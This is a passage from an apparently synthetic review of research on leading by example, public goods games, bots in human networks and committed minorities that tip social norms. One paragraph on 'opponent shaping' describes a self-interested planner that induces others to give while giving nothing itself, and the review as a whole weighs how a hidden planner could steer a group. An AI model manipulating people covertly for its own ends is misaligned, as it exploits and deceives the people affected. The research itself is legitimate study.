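Groups also did better when the same person led throughout. Contributions were 13 to 17 points lower in studies where the role passed between players, and Eichenseer found that frequent changes make leading less effective. Unlike someone who leads for one round, a permanent leader can expect to benefit later from setting a good example. Followers may also find it easier to rely on one consistent person than on several people with different habits. The comparison is largely between studies that differed in other ways, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

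Gürerk and colleagues, who ran the Aachen experiment, found that rewards and punishments both raised contributions more than leading by example did. Once leaders could use either one, going first added nothing to its effect. Setting an example is therefore most useful to actors who can't reward or punish.

### What it costs to lead

The leader's curse is a comparison with followers, and leaders may still be no worse off than if nobody had led. The average contributions above can be put into the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4:

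| | Tokens given | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Player in a group with no leader | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| Leader | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

In this calculation, the leader earns about the same as a player in a group with no leader, and each follower earns about 2 tokens more. Eichenseer also finds, from the experiments themselves, that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader.

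Leading could even be profitable. Contributing an extra token costs the leader 0.6 net. If each of three followers responds by adding 0.7 of a token, the pot grows by another 2.1 tokens and the leader gets back 0.84. The leader breaks even when each follower adds half a token. The true response may be well below 0.7, and if it is below 0.5, the leader loses money.

Leading can be hard to keep up even when it is profitable, because the leader sees others earn more by doing less. Eichenseer reports that only a small proportion of people are willing to lead. A planner that cares about what the group does, and not about its own share of the money, can keep leading when an ordinary leader would feel exploited and give up.

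### Followers come to watch one another

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, looked more closely at what happens when ordinary leaders become discouraged. In their experiment, 96 students in Erfurt played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Half of the groups had a leader. In every round, the students also predicted what the others would contribute, and earned money for accurate predictions. Followers made their predictions after seeing the leader's contribution.

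In the first round, the more the leader gave, the more followers expected from one another, and they gave almost exactly what they expected. Among students with the same expectations, those with a leader contributed about as much as those without one. This is good evidence that the leader influenced followers mainly by changing their beliefs about one another. If followers had also felt strongly and personally obliged to the leader, they would probably have given more than students with the same expectations but no leader.

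From the second round onwards, followers could also see how the others had responded. A follower's expectations rose by 0.37 tokens for each extra token the leader gave, and by 0.52 for each extra token in the other followers' average contribution from the previous round. Groups that started with low contributions tended to keep them low. Leaders gave about as much as they expected from followers, followers gave 1.6 tokens less than the leader on average, and everyone's contributions declined. Over the ten rounds, groups with a leader averaged 9.6 tokens and groups without one averaged 10.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

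Gächter and Renner conclude that a leader can hardly correct a bad start, but their estimates suggest that a leader who persists can do more. Suppose followers have sunk to giving 5 tokens each and the leader starts giving all 20 every round. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, followers would give about 10 tokens in the first round, 12 and 14 in the next two, and eventually level off near 16. The leader's influence builds because each follower responds to the leader and then to the other followers, who have also responded to the leader.

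The figure of 16 tokens is probably too high. It is three times the 5.3 tokens calculated earlier from the Zurich tables for a planner who gives everything as an ordinary member of the group. The leaders in Erfurt also adjusted to their followers, so some of the change attributed to leaders may have started with the followers. But this doesn't show that a persistent leader would fail, because most leaders in the experiment gave up. The difference between 5 and 16 tokens is large enough to determine whether leading is worth the cost, and only an experiment with leaders who never reduce their contributions could show which figure is closer.

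Other experiments also suggest that a bad start is hard to undo. In *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* (Zhou, Liu and Ho, 2015), people played a game of trust with a series of different groups. Early experiences affected them more than later ones, and selfish behaviour affected them more than cooperative behaviour. It took three cooperative groups in a row to cancel out the effect of one selfish group.

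People may also ignore good examples from strangers. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) found that participants who had no social closeness to their peers copied violations of a norm but not compliance with it. Participants who felt close to their peers copied both, and compliance stopped declining. An outside planner may therefore have to become part of the group before the planner's good example has any effect, although a bad example could do damage straight away.

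### When members benefit unequally

A leader's contribution is harder to interpret when members gain different amounts from the pot. In a Munich experiment that Eisenkopf and Kölpin included in their data, each token in the pot returned 0.8 to two members of the group and 0.4 to the other two. Groups with a leader contributed 43 per cent of their money, compared with 36 per cent for groups without one, but the difference could be due to chance.

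Followers seemed to disagree about how much they should give in response to the leader. When a high-return member led and gave one more token, the other high-return member added about 0.6 tokens, but each low-return member added only 0.15. Someone who gets half as much from the pot can reasonably think equal contributions unfair. When a low-return member led and gave one more token, low-return followers added about 0.3 tokens, and high-return followers did not add significantly more, although they gained twice as much from the pot. Both kinds of follower seemed to favour whichever idea of fairness let them give less.

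The Munich researchers also let members volunteer to lead. Contributions averaged 9.7 tokens out of 20 in rounds when somebody volunteered, compared with 7.2 in groups that never had a leader. But in about a quarter of the rounds nobody volunteered, and contributions averaged only 4.6, perhaps because everyone could see that nobody was willing to go first. Followers also fell further short of leaders who volunteered than of leaders the experimenter picked. A planner who sets an example is always a volunteer, and the others may assume that someone who chose to make a sacrifice doesn't mind making it.

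### Elected leaders in Bolivia

A planner can learn little from randomly chosen student leaders about leading people who know it. Jack and Recalde tested leading by example in 52 rural communities in Bolivia, each with its own elected leader. They invited about a dozen people in each community to a meeting and paid each of them 10 bolivianos for attending and 35 for answering a survey, a day's farm wage in total. The participants could then give some of the money towards environmental books for the local school. Every 10 bolivianos bought one book.

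The researchers divided each meeting into two groups of four to six people. In some groups, everyone gave in private. In others, either the elected head or a randomly chosen villager gave first, in public. The followers always gave in private and knew that nobody would reveal their contributions, even to the head. So although elected heads have some power in their communities, they couldn't use it to punish anyone for giving too little.

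A group gave about 9 bolivianos more, or roughly 20 per cent, when the elected head led. A randomly chosen leader did not raise the total. Most of the increase seems to have come from the heads themselves, who gave about 6 bolivianos more when they led than the average person gave in private. That leaves about 3 bolivianos from all the followers together, too little to distinguish from chance.

But followers did respond to how much the head gave. When the head gave at least 10 bolivianos, followers were 15 percentage points more likely to give that much than people in groups without a leader. When the head gave less, followers were 19 points less likely to give at least 10 than people in those groups. The small average effect therefore combines the good influence of generous heads with the bad influence of stingy ones, and a planner who is always generous might do better than the average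 suggests. But Jack and Recalde let the leaders choose their own contributions, so heads who gave a lot may have differed in other ways that made people follow them.

The experiment also tested for signalling, in which followers take a generous gift as evidence that the books are good. The leader and about half of the participants had a chance to look through the books before anyone mentioned contributions. When a randomly chosen leader gave generously, only followers who hadn't seen the books gave more, as signalling would predict. When a randomly chosen leader gave little, only followers who had seen the books gave less, which fits signalling less well.

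Generous heads raised contributions among both kinds of follower, so people were probably responding to more than information about the books. They may have respected the head's judgement or cared about the head's approval, even when they gave in secret. Randomly chosen leaders who resembled the heads in traits such as schooling, wealth and attendance at meetings also gave more and seemed to have more influence, though the evidence for this is weak. If this is right, part of a head's influence comes from being the sort of person the community would elect, and a planner without a title could have some of that influence too.

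### Does the norm outlast the leader?

A planner would do much better if people kept up a norm without its help than if it had to keep contributing forever. Harrell (2019), in *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, tested whether people do this, using groups of four that played nine ordinary rounds of the public goods game and then nine rounds with punishment. In 28 groups, only one randomly chosen leader could deduct points from the others, while in another 27 every member could. The leader's contribution was visible after each round, but the leader did not go first.

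Followers took particular notice of the leader. For each extra token a leader gave, followers gave 0.18 tokens more in the next round, even after Harrell allowed for what they had given before and for the group's average. Harrell then announced an unexpected extra round in which nobody could punish anyone or see what the others gave. Each extra token the leader had given in the last round with punishment was associated with about half a token more from each follower in this anonymous round. In groups where everyone could punish, the contribution of a randomly chosen member had no significant effect.

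Unlike a planner without power, the leaders in this experiment could punish. Leaders' actual deductions had no measurable effect on what followers gave next. But contributions jumped by almost 3 tokens as soon as punishment became possible, and the threat may have made followers watch the leader more closely than someone who couldn't punish. Harrell also did not assign the leaders' contributions at random, so something other than the leader's example may explain why generous groups had generous leaders, although the analysis accounted for how much people gave before there was a leader.

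The leader's influence seems to have lasted through habit. Once Harrell accounted for how much followers had given during the rounds with punishment, the leader's own contributions no longer predicted what followers gave in the anonymous round. Followers of generous leaders had become used to giving more, and they did so again when nobody was looking. They made only one anonymous decision, right after the earlier rounds and without seeing what anyone else gave. Over many rounds, they would have seen that some others were giving less than they were, which is how contributions decline in groups that never had a leader.

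## What can one unannounced member of a group achieve?

Followers in the experiments above knew who the leader was. A planner that joins a group as an ordinary member lacks that advantage. It contributes at the same time as everyone else, nobody watches it in particular, and the others may see only the group's total contribution. It can still try to influence them by repeatedly giving more than they expect.

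### A planner trained by trial and error

*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, 2024) simulates a planner of this kind. Four players play 25 rounds of the one-token public goods game described earlier, except that they can give any fraction of the token. Three are simple learning programs that stand in for people. The fourth is the planner, which uses reinforcement learning. During four million training steps, it tries different contributions and comes to favour those that bring it the highest score. The score depends only on what the three learners give, not on the planner's own earnings, and the planner can influence the learners only through its contributions.

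Each learner has an amount, p, that it intends to give, and its actual contribution varies randomly around p. After each round, it compares its payoff with 1, which is what everyone would earn if nobody gave anything. It is satisfied with 1 or more. A satisfied learner does more of what it has just done, so p rises after a contribution of at least 0.4 and falls after a smaller one. A dissatisfied learner does the opposite. The size of the change depends on

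s = tanh(0.4 × (payoff − 1))

where tanh is a function that keeps s between −1 and 1. The new value of p is then:

| Last contribution | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Dissatisfied (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.4 | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| Less than 0.4 | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

Kulkarni and Brunswicker took this rule from Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, but their paper swaps the two formulas in the bottom row. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.16, the swapped formula moves a satisfied learner to −0.10, which is not a possible contribution, instead of the correct 0.042. The swap may be only a printing error. If the simulations contain it too, their learners settled into low giving faster than they should have. Most readers can't check, because Kulkarni and Brunswicker share their code only on request.

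Ezaki and colleagues designed the learners to explain why people look like conditional cooperators. A learner never sees what the others give. But giving pays well when the others are generous, so it becomes a habit, and it pays badly when they are not. As a result, the learner appears to match the group. It also reproduces a pattern called moody conditional cooperation, in which players who gave last time respond to how much the others gave, while players who kept their money hardly respond. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues compared this kind of learning with games that people played and concluded that it accounts for the pattern (*Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, 2017).

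### When is a learner satisfied?

Suppose a learner gives a, and the other three members give T in total. Its payoff is 1 − a + 0.4(a + T), which is at least 1 when

0.4T ≥ 0.6a, or T ≥ 1.5a

Since T comes from three people, a learner is satisfied when the others give, on average, at least half as much as it does.

The planner's token can be enough to stop a cooperative learner from giving up. If the planner gives its whole token and the other two learners give nothing, T is 1, and a learner who gives two thirds of a token or less is satisfied. A learner who gives 0.5 earns 1.1, and its p rises from 0.5 to 0.52. Without the planner's token, the same learner would have earned 0.7, and its p would have fallen to 0.44.

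The planner's generosity strengthens whatever habit each learner already has, including free riding. A learner who gives nothing while the planner gives everything earns 1.4, more than any learner who contributed, and so becomes more inclined to give nothing. Free riders in this model are always satisfied, because anyone who keeps the whole token earns at least 1.

The effect therefore depends on where the group starts. The table below covers the case where all three learners intend to give the same amount and give exactly that.

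| Each learner gives | Next round, if the planner gives 0 | Next round, if the planner gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The planner's full token helps most when the learners give moderate amounts. When they already give a lot, they need little help to continue, and when they give little, the token makes matters slightly worse. A group with low contributions can recover mainly through random variation in what the learners give. A learner that intends to give 0.3 will give at least 0.4 in about a third of rounds, and if the planner's token makes such a round satisfying, the learner's intended contribution, p, goes up.

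Kulkarni and Brunswicker describe the planner as creating a social norm, but the learners respond only to their earnings and have no beliefs about what others do or approve of. Giving each learner 0.4 tokens directly would have exactly the same effect as a planner putting a whole token in the pot. Real people don't respond only to their earnings. The Zurich students filled in their contribution tables before they had earned anything from the game, so habits formed by past earnings can't explain their answers, although such habits may well matter when people play for many rounds.

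### What the planner learned

Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained two planners. One scored points for the total the learners gave, and the other for the share of their contributions above half a token. Each then played 10,000 games with three learners. For comparison, the researchers ran 10,000 games with a fourth learner in the planner's place.

| Fourth member | Total contributions per game | Share above half a token |
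|---|---|---|
| Another learner | 37.0 | 0.49 |
| Planner scored on the total | 40.0 | 0.55 |
| Planner scored on the share | 40.3 | 0.56 |

Total contributions rose by 8 to 9 per cent. If the totals cover the three learners over 25 rounds, as they appear to, the average learner gave about 0.53 tokens per round instead of 0.49. The difference is certainly not due to chance, but with so many simulated games even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. The two planners' results did not differ significantly.

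The planner may have made a large difference in a few groups and none in most. Learners tended either to give less and less, in what Kulkarni and Brunswicker call doom loops, or to move towards giving everything, and more of them moved towards giving everything when a planner was present. If these learners gave about 0.6 tokens more per round than those in doom loops, an average gain of 0.04 would mean that the planner changed the course of roughly one learner in 15.

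Both planners learned to give much more than an ordinary learner for about the first seven rounds and then to cut back. The learners' contributions did not clearly begin to rise until around round 10. Giving early makes sense because the learners start at random levels that average about 0.5, where a gift has the most effect. Kulkarni and Brunswicker conclude that early giving establishes a norm that the learners maintain themselves, so the planner can then give less.

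But the planner had no reason to contribute less, since its own earnings didn't count towards its score. It may have cut back because its later contributions made so little difference that training never pushed them up. Or it may have kept giving in groups that were doing well and stopped in groups that were doing badly, where giving seems to do harm, judging by the table above. The average over 10,000 games would look much the same in either case.

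The experiment didn't compare the planner with a member that gives a full token every round, a strategy that needs no training. The ordinary learner in the fourth seat gave only about half a token, so the experiment shows that a generous member does more good than an average one, but not that the planner's schedule is better than constant full giving. Kulkarni and Brunswicker also acknowledge that their learners were all alike. They included no unconditional free riders like those among the Zurich students. Ezaki and colleagues did include free riders in their simulations, and found that the learners still behaved like conditional cooperators when as many as half the players were free riders. They had no planner, however, so their result doesn't show whether one could still raise contributions in such a group.

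The planner's generosity also lowers its own earnings, even if it doesn't mind. If it gave half a token more than an ordinary member in each of the first seven rounds and the same amount after that, it would lose 2.1 tokens net on its extra giving. The 3 extra tokens from the learners would return only 1.2 tokens to it, so an actor that cared about its own earnings would do better to give the same as an ordinary member throughout.

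Computer scientists call it "opponent shaping" when an agent learns to influence how other agents learn. An ordinary learning agent treats the others as part of its surroundings and looks for the action that earns the most given their present behaviour. A shaping agent also considers how its action now will change what the others do several rounds later. Kulkarni and Brunswicker don't use the term, but their planner fits it, because its score covers the whole game and the others learn throughout. Shaping need not benefit the group. When each learner gives 0.8 tokens, their contributions hold steady even if the planner gives nothing. A planner that cared only about its own earnings could therefore encourage the others to give and then give nothing itself, earning 1.96 tokens in such a round instead of the 1.36 it would earn by contributing its own token.

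### A test with people

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, formed groups of three people and one bot, a computer-controlled player. In each of ten rounds, every member had 100 tokens and could give any number of them to a shared pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.5 and was split equally, so each token given returned 0.375 to every member. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other member had given. Depending on the group, the bot always gave all 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or gave the group's average from the previous round. Participants didn't know which strategy their bot followed. The researchers told about half of them that the fourth member was an AI and the rest that it was human.

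The bot's strategy made no significant difference to how much the 236 participants in the final sample gave. With every kind of bot, people started by giving 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to between 30 and 40. Contributions were slightly higher with the bot that always gave, and lowest with the bot that matched the average, lower even than with the bot that gave nothing.

This is discouraging for a planner, but less conclusive than it looks. The statistical model compares bots while holding constant what the other members gave in the previous round. Those contributions seem to include the bot's own, in which case the model removes most of the effect a bot could have. Participants never saw the bot act, so it could influence them only by changing the group's total, and comparing people who saw the same total will miss that influence.

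A better guide is how strongly people responded to the others' contributions. In the model, a participant contributes about 25 tokens, plus 0.28 for each token they gave in the previous round, plus 0.14 for each token from the others. Mutzner and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.14 applies to the others' average or to their sum, but only the average fits the other numbers. The median group gave 41 tokens, and a group in which everyone gives the same amount would settle at about 43 if the 0.14 applies to the average, or about 84 if it applies to the sum.

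The bot is one of three other members, so switching it from giving nothing to giving everything raises the others' average by 33 tokens. That would raise each participant's next contribution by 0.14 × 33, a little under 5 tokens out of 100. Because people also repeat what they did before and respond to one another, the difference would grow to about 7 tokens after a few rounds. A planner who gave everything, in place of someone who gave nothing, would therefore change the group only slightly. Mutzner and colleagues make the more general point that one member's behaviour is hard to notice when people see only a total.

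By a rough calculation, the experiment had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference if the effect was this size. The gap between the two extreme bots would average about 6 tokens over the ten rounds, with a standard error of about 3.3 tokens.

The true chance was probably lower. Participants in the same group saw the same totals and influenced one another, so their contributions were not independent. Mutzner and colleagues' model accounts for differences between individuals but not between groups, so it treats 236 people in about 80 groups as 236 independent observations. This makes all their estimates look more precise than they are.

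The same problem affects their main finding, which concerns the label. Earlier experiments, mostly with pairs, had found that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. Here, people who believed they were playing with an AI gave only 0.4 tokens less than the others, and the researchers concluded that any real difference was smaller than 5 tokens, a limit they chose after registering their plans for the study. If contributions within a group were strongly correlated, at around 0.5, the plausible range would extend just past that limit. If the correlation were weaker, the conclusion would hold. The label probably mattered little in this setting, where nobody could tell what the supposed AI had done. It also made no significant difference afterwards, when participants chose once whether to cooperate with one member of their group.

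Participants' views about what people should give suggest another reason why an extremely generous member might have little effect. On a four-point scale, they rated giving nothing as very inappropriate (1.3) and giving 50 tokens as fairly appropriate (3.2). They rated giving 75 and giving 100 equally, at 3.45, only slightly higher than giving 50. Someone who thinks giving half is nearly as good as giving everything may admire a member who gives everything but feel no need to do the same.

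### When people can see who gives

One way to avoid this dilution is to let people see individual contributions. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, did this with players recruited online. Each game had 24 players in a network, and each player shared a pot with five neighbours and saw what each had given. In some games, a computer secretly controlled four of the players, placed so that nearly every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. The computer players gave either everything or nothing throughout.

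People gave more than usual when their computer neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing. In the games where the network was four separate groups of six, each extra point from a generous computer player led its five neighbours to give about 1.04 more points in total, or 0.2 each. The totals in the other four networks ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 points, but each comes from only two to four games.

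If Mutzner and colleagues' participants had responded as strongly as Suri and Watts's, those with the bot that always gave would have contributed about 20 tokens more than those with the bot that never did. Even a fairly small experiment would have detected that. Visibility probably explains some of the difference between the two results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, many of Suri and Watts's players had played before, some of them dozens of times.

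Suri and Watts call the generous players cost-effective because, in most networks, their neighbours together gave at least as much extra as they did. A planner would still lose money, because each extra point it gives costs it 0.6 net and the neighbours' 1.04 extra points would return only about 0.4. It would need 1.5 extra points from them to break even. A response of 0.2 from each neighbour is also much weaker than the 0.5 that Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated for groups of six with a leader who visibly goes first.

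People with two generous computer neighbours gave less than people with one, though still more than people with none. Suri and Watts suggest that when others give a great deal, people are more tempted to take advantage of them than to match them. Generosity also did not spread beyond immediate neighbours. People two steps away from a generous computer player gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in ordinary games. A planner with several agents should therefore spread them out so that each can influence its own neighbours.

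Visible generosity doesn't always work, either. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a similar game in which 16 people chose in each of 30 rounds whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65 to 36 per cent. When each person had one extra neighbour, a bot that always cooperated, cooperation declined in much the same way. Bots that copied their human neighbour's choice from the previous round made no material difference either.

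Each person in this game had, on average, four or five human neighbours besides the bot, so the bot's share of the neighbourhood was about the same as in Suri and Watts's games. But this game was three times as long, and people had to cooperate with all their neighbours or none, so they couldn't give just a little more. Each kind of bot also played in only eight groups, too few to rule out a modest effect.

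### Changing who meets whom

The bots that did succeed in that experiment all cooperated, but they also offered people a chance to change their neighbours, and people could refuse. The results depended on which changes the bots proposed.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A link to someone who had cooperated | 70% | 32% |
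| A random change | 67% | 68% |
| A chance to drop someone who had not cooperated | 60% | 79% |

Introducing people to cooperators let free riders attach themselves to the most generous members, who then became discouraged. Helping people leave free riders had the opposite effect. In a further experiment, a single bot with five links raised cooperation among 16 people. The bot moved away from free riders and helped its cooperative neighbours do the same. Once a neighbour was surrounded by cooperators, the bot introduced that person to other people.

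In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues let a planner learn which links to recommend. Like Kulkarni and Brunswicker, they trained it on simulated players, but they fitted those players to data from real games and then tested the planner on 208 people in 13 groups. By round 15, 77.7 per cent of them were cooperating, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed networks and 61.2 per cent under a rule that simply grouped cooperators together.

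The planner had learned to be surprisingly kind to free riders. It connected cooperators with one another and almost always recommended breaking links between two free riders. Early in the game it also linked free riders with cooperators, and it recommended cutting more of those links only later. Free riders ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. McKee and colleagues wrote a simple set of rules imitating this strategy that worked about as well as the trained planner. Another planner created about as many links without considering who had cooperated, and cooperation fell.

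This seems to contradict Shirado and Christakis's finding that bots did harm when they introduced people to cooperators. But those bots only added links, so a cooperator could end up linked to any number of free riders. McKee's planner also removed links, and it gave each free rider only a few cooperators to learn from or exploit.

Both kinds of planner leave people free to refuse, and neither pays them. They are more like a cafeteria manager who arranges the food than a customer who chooses from it. McKee's planner also sees the whole network and everyone's last choice, which an ordinary member can't. When a link to a cooperative neighbour is broken, a free rider loses 10 cents a round. Shirado and Christakis describe their method as a decentralised form of ostracism, which is hard to distinguish from punishment. But lost income can't fully explain people's behaviour, because free riders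 in the groups with McKee's planner still earned at least as much as cooperators, and most people cooperated anyway.

### Bots that sometimes act at random

A group can also fail when nobody has a selfish reason to hold back. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis gave groups of 20 a colouring puzzle. Each player had to choose green, orange or purple so that no two neighbours in the network had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. Everyone earned more the sooner the group finished, and the time limit was five minutes.

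Groups often got stuck when two neighbours still clashed but no player could improve matters by changing colour alone. To escape, someone had to choose a colour that temporarily made things worse. Players who try to avoid clashes with their neighbours won't do this, so a planner can help by sometimes choosing such a colour.

Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 players with bots, without telling the others. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many neighbours, few neighbours or a random position. Groups did best with well-connected bots that acted randomly 10 per cent of the time. Of these groups, 85 per cent solved the puzzle, compared with 67 per cent of all-human groups, and their median time was 103 seconds, compared with 232.

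Of the nine combinations, only this one was significantly faster than people alone (p = 0.015), and one such result in nine comparisons could fairly easily arise by chance. It is still worth taking seriously because the researchers' theory had suggested in advance that a little randomness might help, and because another 20 groups did about equally well with the same kind of bot when the players knew about the bots. The bots also did as well as three players fixed from the start at colours from a complete solution, even though the bots knew only what their neighbours were doing.

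Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them more rigid, so deadlocks lasted longer. Bots that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. When bots acted randomly 10 per cent of the time, well-connected people experimented more and people at the edge of the network experimented less, and there were fewer deadlocks even between people who had no bot as a neighbour. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

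These bots influenced players beyond their neighbours, but generous players in the public goods game did not. Suri and Watts suggest that this is because each player's change in a coordination game gives the next player a reason to change too, while a gift to a common pot gives others no such incentive. The gift's influence can therefore stop at the first person who decides to keep the money.

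## How many committed actors does it take to overturn an established norm?

In a coordination game, each actor that changes its behaviour encourages others to follow, so a planner that controls enough actors may be able to start a change that continues by itself. A committed minority consists of group members who keep to one behaviour whatever the others do, and the critical mass is the smallest such minority that overturns an established convention.

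### Why a lone dissenter fails

Suppose the members of a group meet at random in pairs. Two people who both use the old option get a each, two who both use the new option get b each, and two who differ get nothing. If a share x of the people someone meets use the new option, it pays that person xb on average, and the old option pays (1 − x)a. Switching is worthwhile if

xb > (1 − x)a, which means x > a / (a + b)

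*Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) derives the same rule for people who deal with a fixed set of contacts. If the options are equally good, people switch once more than half of their contacts use the new one. If the new option is three times as valuable, they switch once a quarter do.

In the earlier example of ten people with equally good options, switching became worthwhile only once there were five dissenters. If the new option is three times as good (a = 1 and b = 3), three dissenters are enough. With two, each of the others would get 7/9 from the old option and 6/9 from the new one. With three, they would get 6/9 and 9/9, so all seven of the others do better to switch. A group can therefore stay with a convention worth a third as much as the alternative, even if everybody knows the alternative is better.

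### How memory and luck lower the number

This calculation assumes that people know how common each option is. In practice they judge from recent encounters, and some will happen to meet several dissenters in a short time.

In the supplementary materials (2018) to an experiment on naming conventions, the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues model people who remember the last 12 names they heard and use the most common one. If 25 per cent of the group is committed to a new name and nobody else uses it, the others will have heard it three times in their last 12 encounters on average. But about 1.4 per cent of them will have heard it at least seven times and will switch. Most soon switch back. Until they do, they make the new name slightly more common, so a few more people hear it seven times. If the committed minority is large enough, people switch faster than they switch back, and eventually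 everyone uses the new name.

In simulations of large groups, the critical mass of committed actors is 24.2 per cent, about half of what the payoffs alone would suggest. It depends heavily on how many past encounters people remember. If they remember only four, they are much more likely to see a majority for the new norm by chance, and the critical mass is not far above 10 per cent. If they remember 100, it is about 40 per cent.

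Other models give even lower numbers. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a naming game in which someone who hears an unfamiliar name adds it to the one they already use, and drops the old name if they hear the new one again straight afterwards. Two encounters can therefore undo a habit, however long it has lasted, and the critical mass is about 10 per cent. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports a critical mass of about 7 per cent in a version where only listeners change their minds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports one between 10 and 40 per cent if some people are more strongly committed than others.

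Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, simulated a case in which one person was enough. They used records of who met whom among 327 people at a French high school, and let people talk in groups as well as pairs. Groups that could agree on a name did so only about a third of the time. Otherwise, their members kept any alternatives they knew. A single committed person overturned the convention in 95 per cent of runs, but made no headway in a comparison run where groups always agreed when they could. Reluctance to drop alternatives lets the new name survive conversations in which everyone could have agreed on the old one. With slightly more reluctance and a committed minority of 3 per cent, neither name won.

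Estimates from real societies vary just as much. Iacopini and colleagues cite work that puts the critical mass at 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about women in corporate leadership, and at 0.3 per cent for changes in English and Spanish usage. A planner therefore has to find out how easily people in its own group give up a habit, and how much worse off they are when they act differently from others, instead of relying on a published figure.

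### An experiment on naming a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the predicted tipping point of roughly 25 per cent with 194 people recruited online. The researchers set up ten groups of 20 to 30 members, including some who secretly worked for them. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for the face, gaining 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they didn't. They saw their partner's answer, but didn't know who the partner was or how many people were in the group.

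Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates then all began entering a different one, such as "Mary", and did so until the end. The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other.

All five smaller minorities failed, including one of 21 per cent. On average, 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name in the final round. All five larger minorities, which made up 25 to 31 per cent of their groups, won over most of the others. Where they made up 25 to 27 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

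This is good evidence that a minority well short of half can overturn a convention, but weaker evidence that the threshold is 25 per cent. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent, and the researchers' simulations suggest that in groups this small, over a short period, the critical mass could be anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent. The closest pair of groups may also have ended differently by chance, rather than because one had an extra confederate. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value.

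The experiment also left out much of what protects real norms. Nobody had a reason to care whether the face was called Mary, and nobody could single out a dissenter for punishment. Players did lose money when they failed to match their partners, but the confederates weren't playing for money. In a group of 24 with six confederates, a confederate would at first have met another one in only 5 of 23 encounters. If confederates had been paid like the other players, each would have lost almost 6 cents a round on average, when everyone had been earning nearly 10 cents a round before.

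Centola and colleagues tried to allow for attachment to the old name in their simulations. A committed minority could still overturn the norm when people valued matching on the old name twice as much as matching on the new one. When this preference was reversed, a minority of less than 10 per cent was enough. A planner would therefore do well to choose a behaviour that people will like once others have adopted it.

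### Groups trapped in a bad norm

A group may not change even when everyone would gain from it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this problem with 1,020 students in 54 groups, usually of 20. In each period, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first they all earned more from blue, but at random times one student after another began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Students who didn't match their partner's choice paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group who chose the partner's colour, so the first to choose green paid the most.

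An ordinary student gains from switching once the share of others choosing green passes

0.5 − 0.5 × (gain from green / largest penalty)

This follows if the penalty is proportional to the share of people choosing the other colour. When a share x chooses green, a green player meets a blue player with probability 1 − x and then incurs 1 − x of the largest penalty. The expected penalty, as a fraction of the largest, is therefore (1 − x)² for a green player and x² for a blue player. The difference is 1 − 2x, and switching to green is worthwhile when the gain from green exceeds it. The threshold is 43 per cent if the gain is 14 per cent of the largest penalty, and 30 per cent if the gain is 40 per cent.

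Someone still has to switch before doing so benefits them. In the model, people switch early if they believe this will bring the general change forward by enough rounds. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, more than half of the students who preferred green would switch early when the threshold was 30 per cent, but only about one in a hundred would when it was 43 per cent.

| Version of the experiment | Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
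|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

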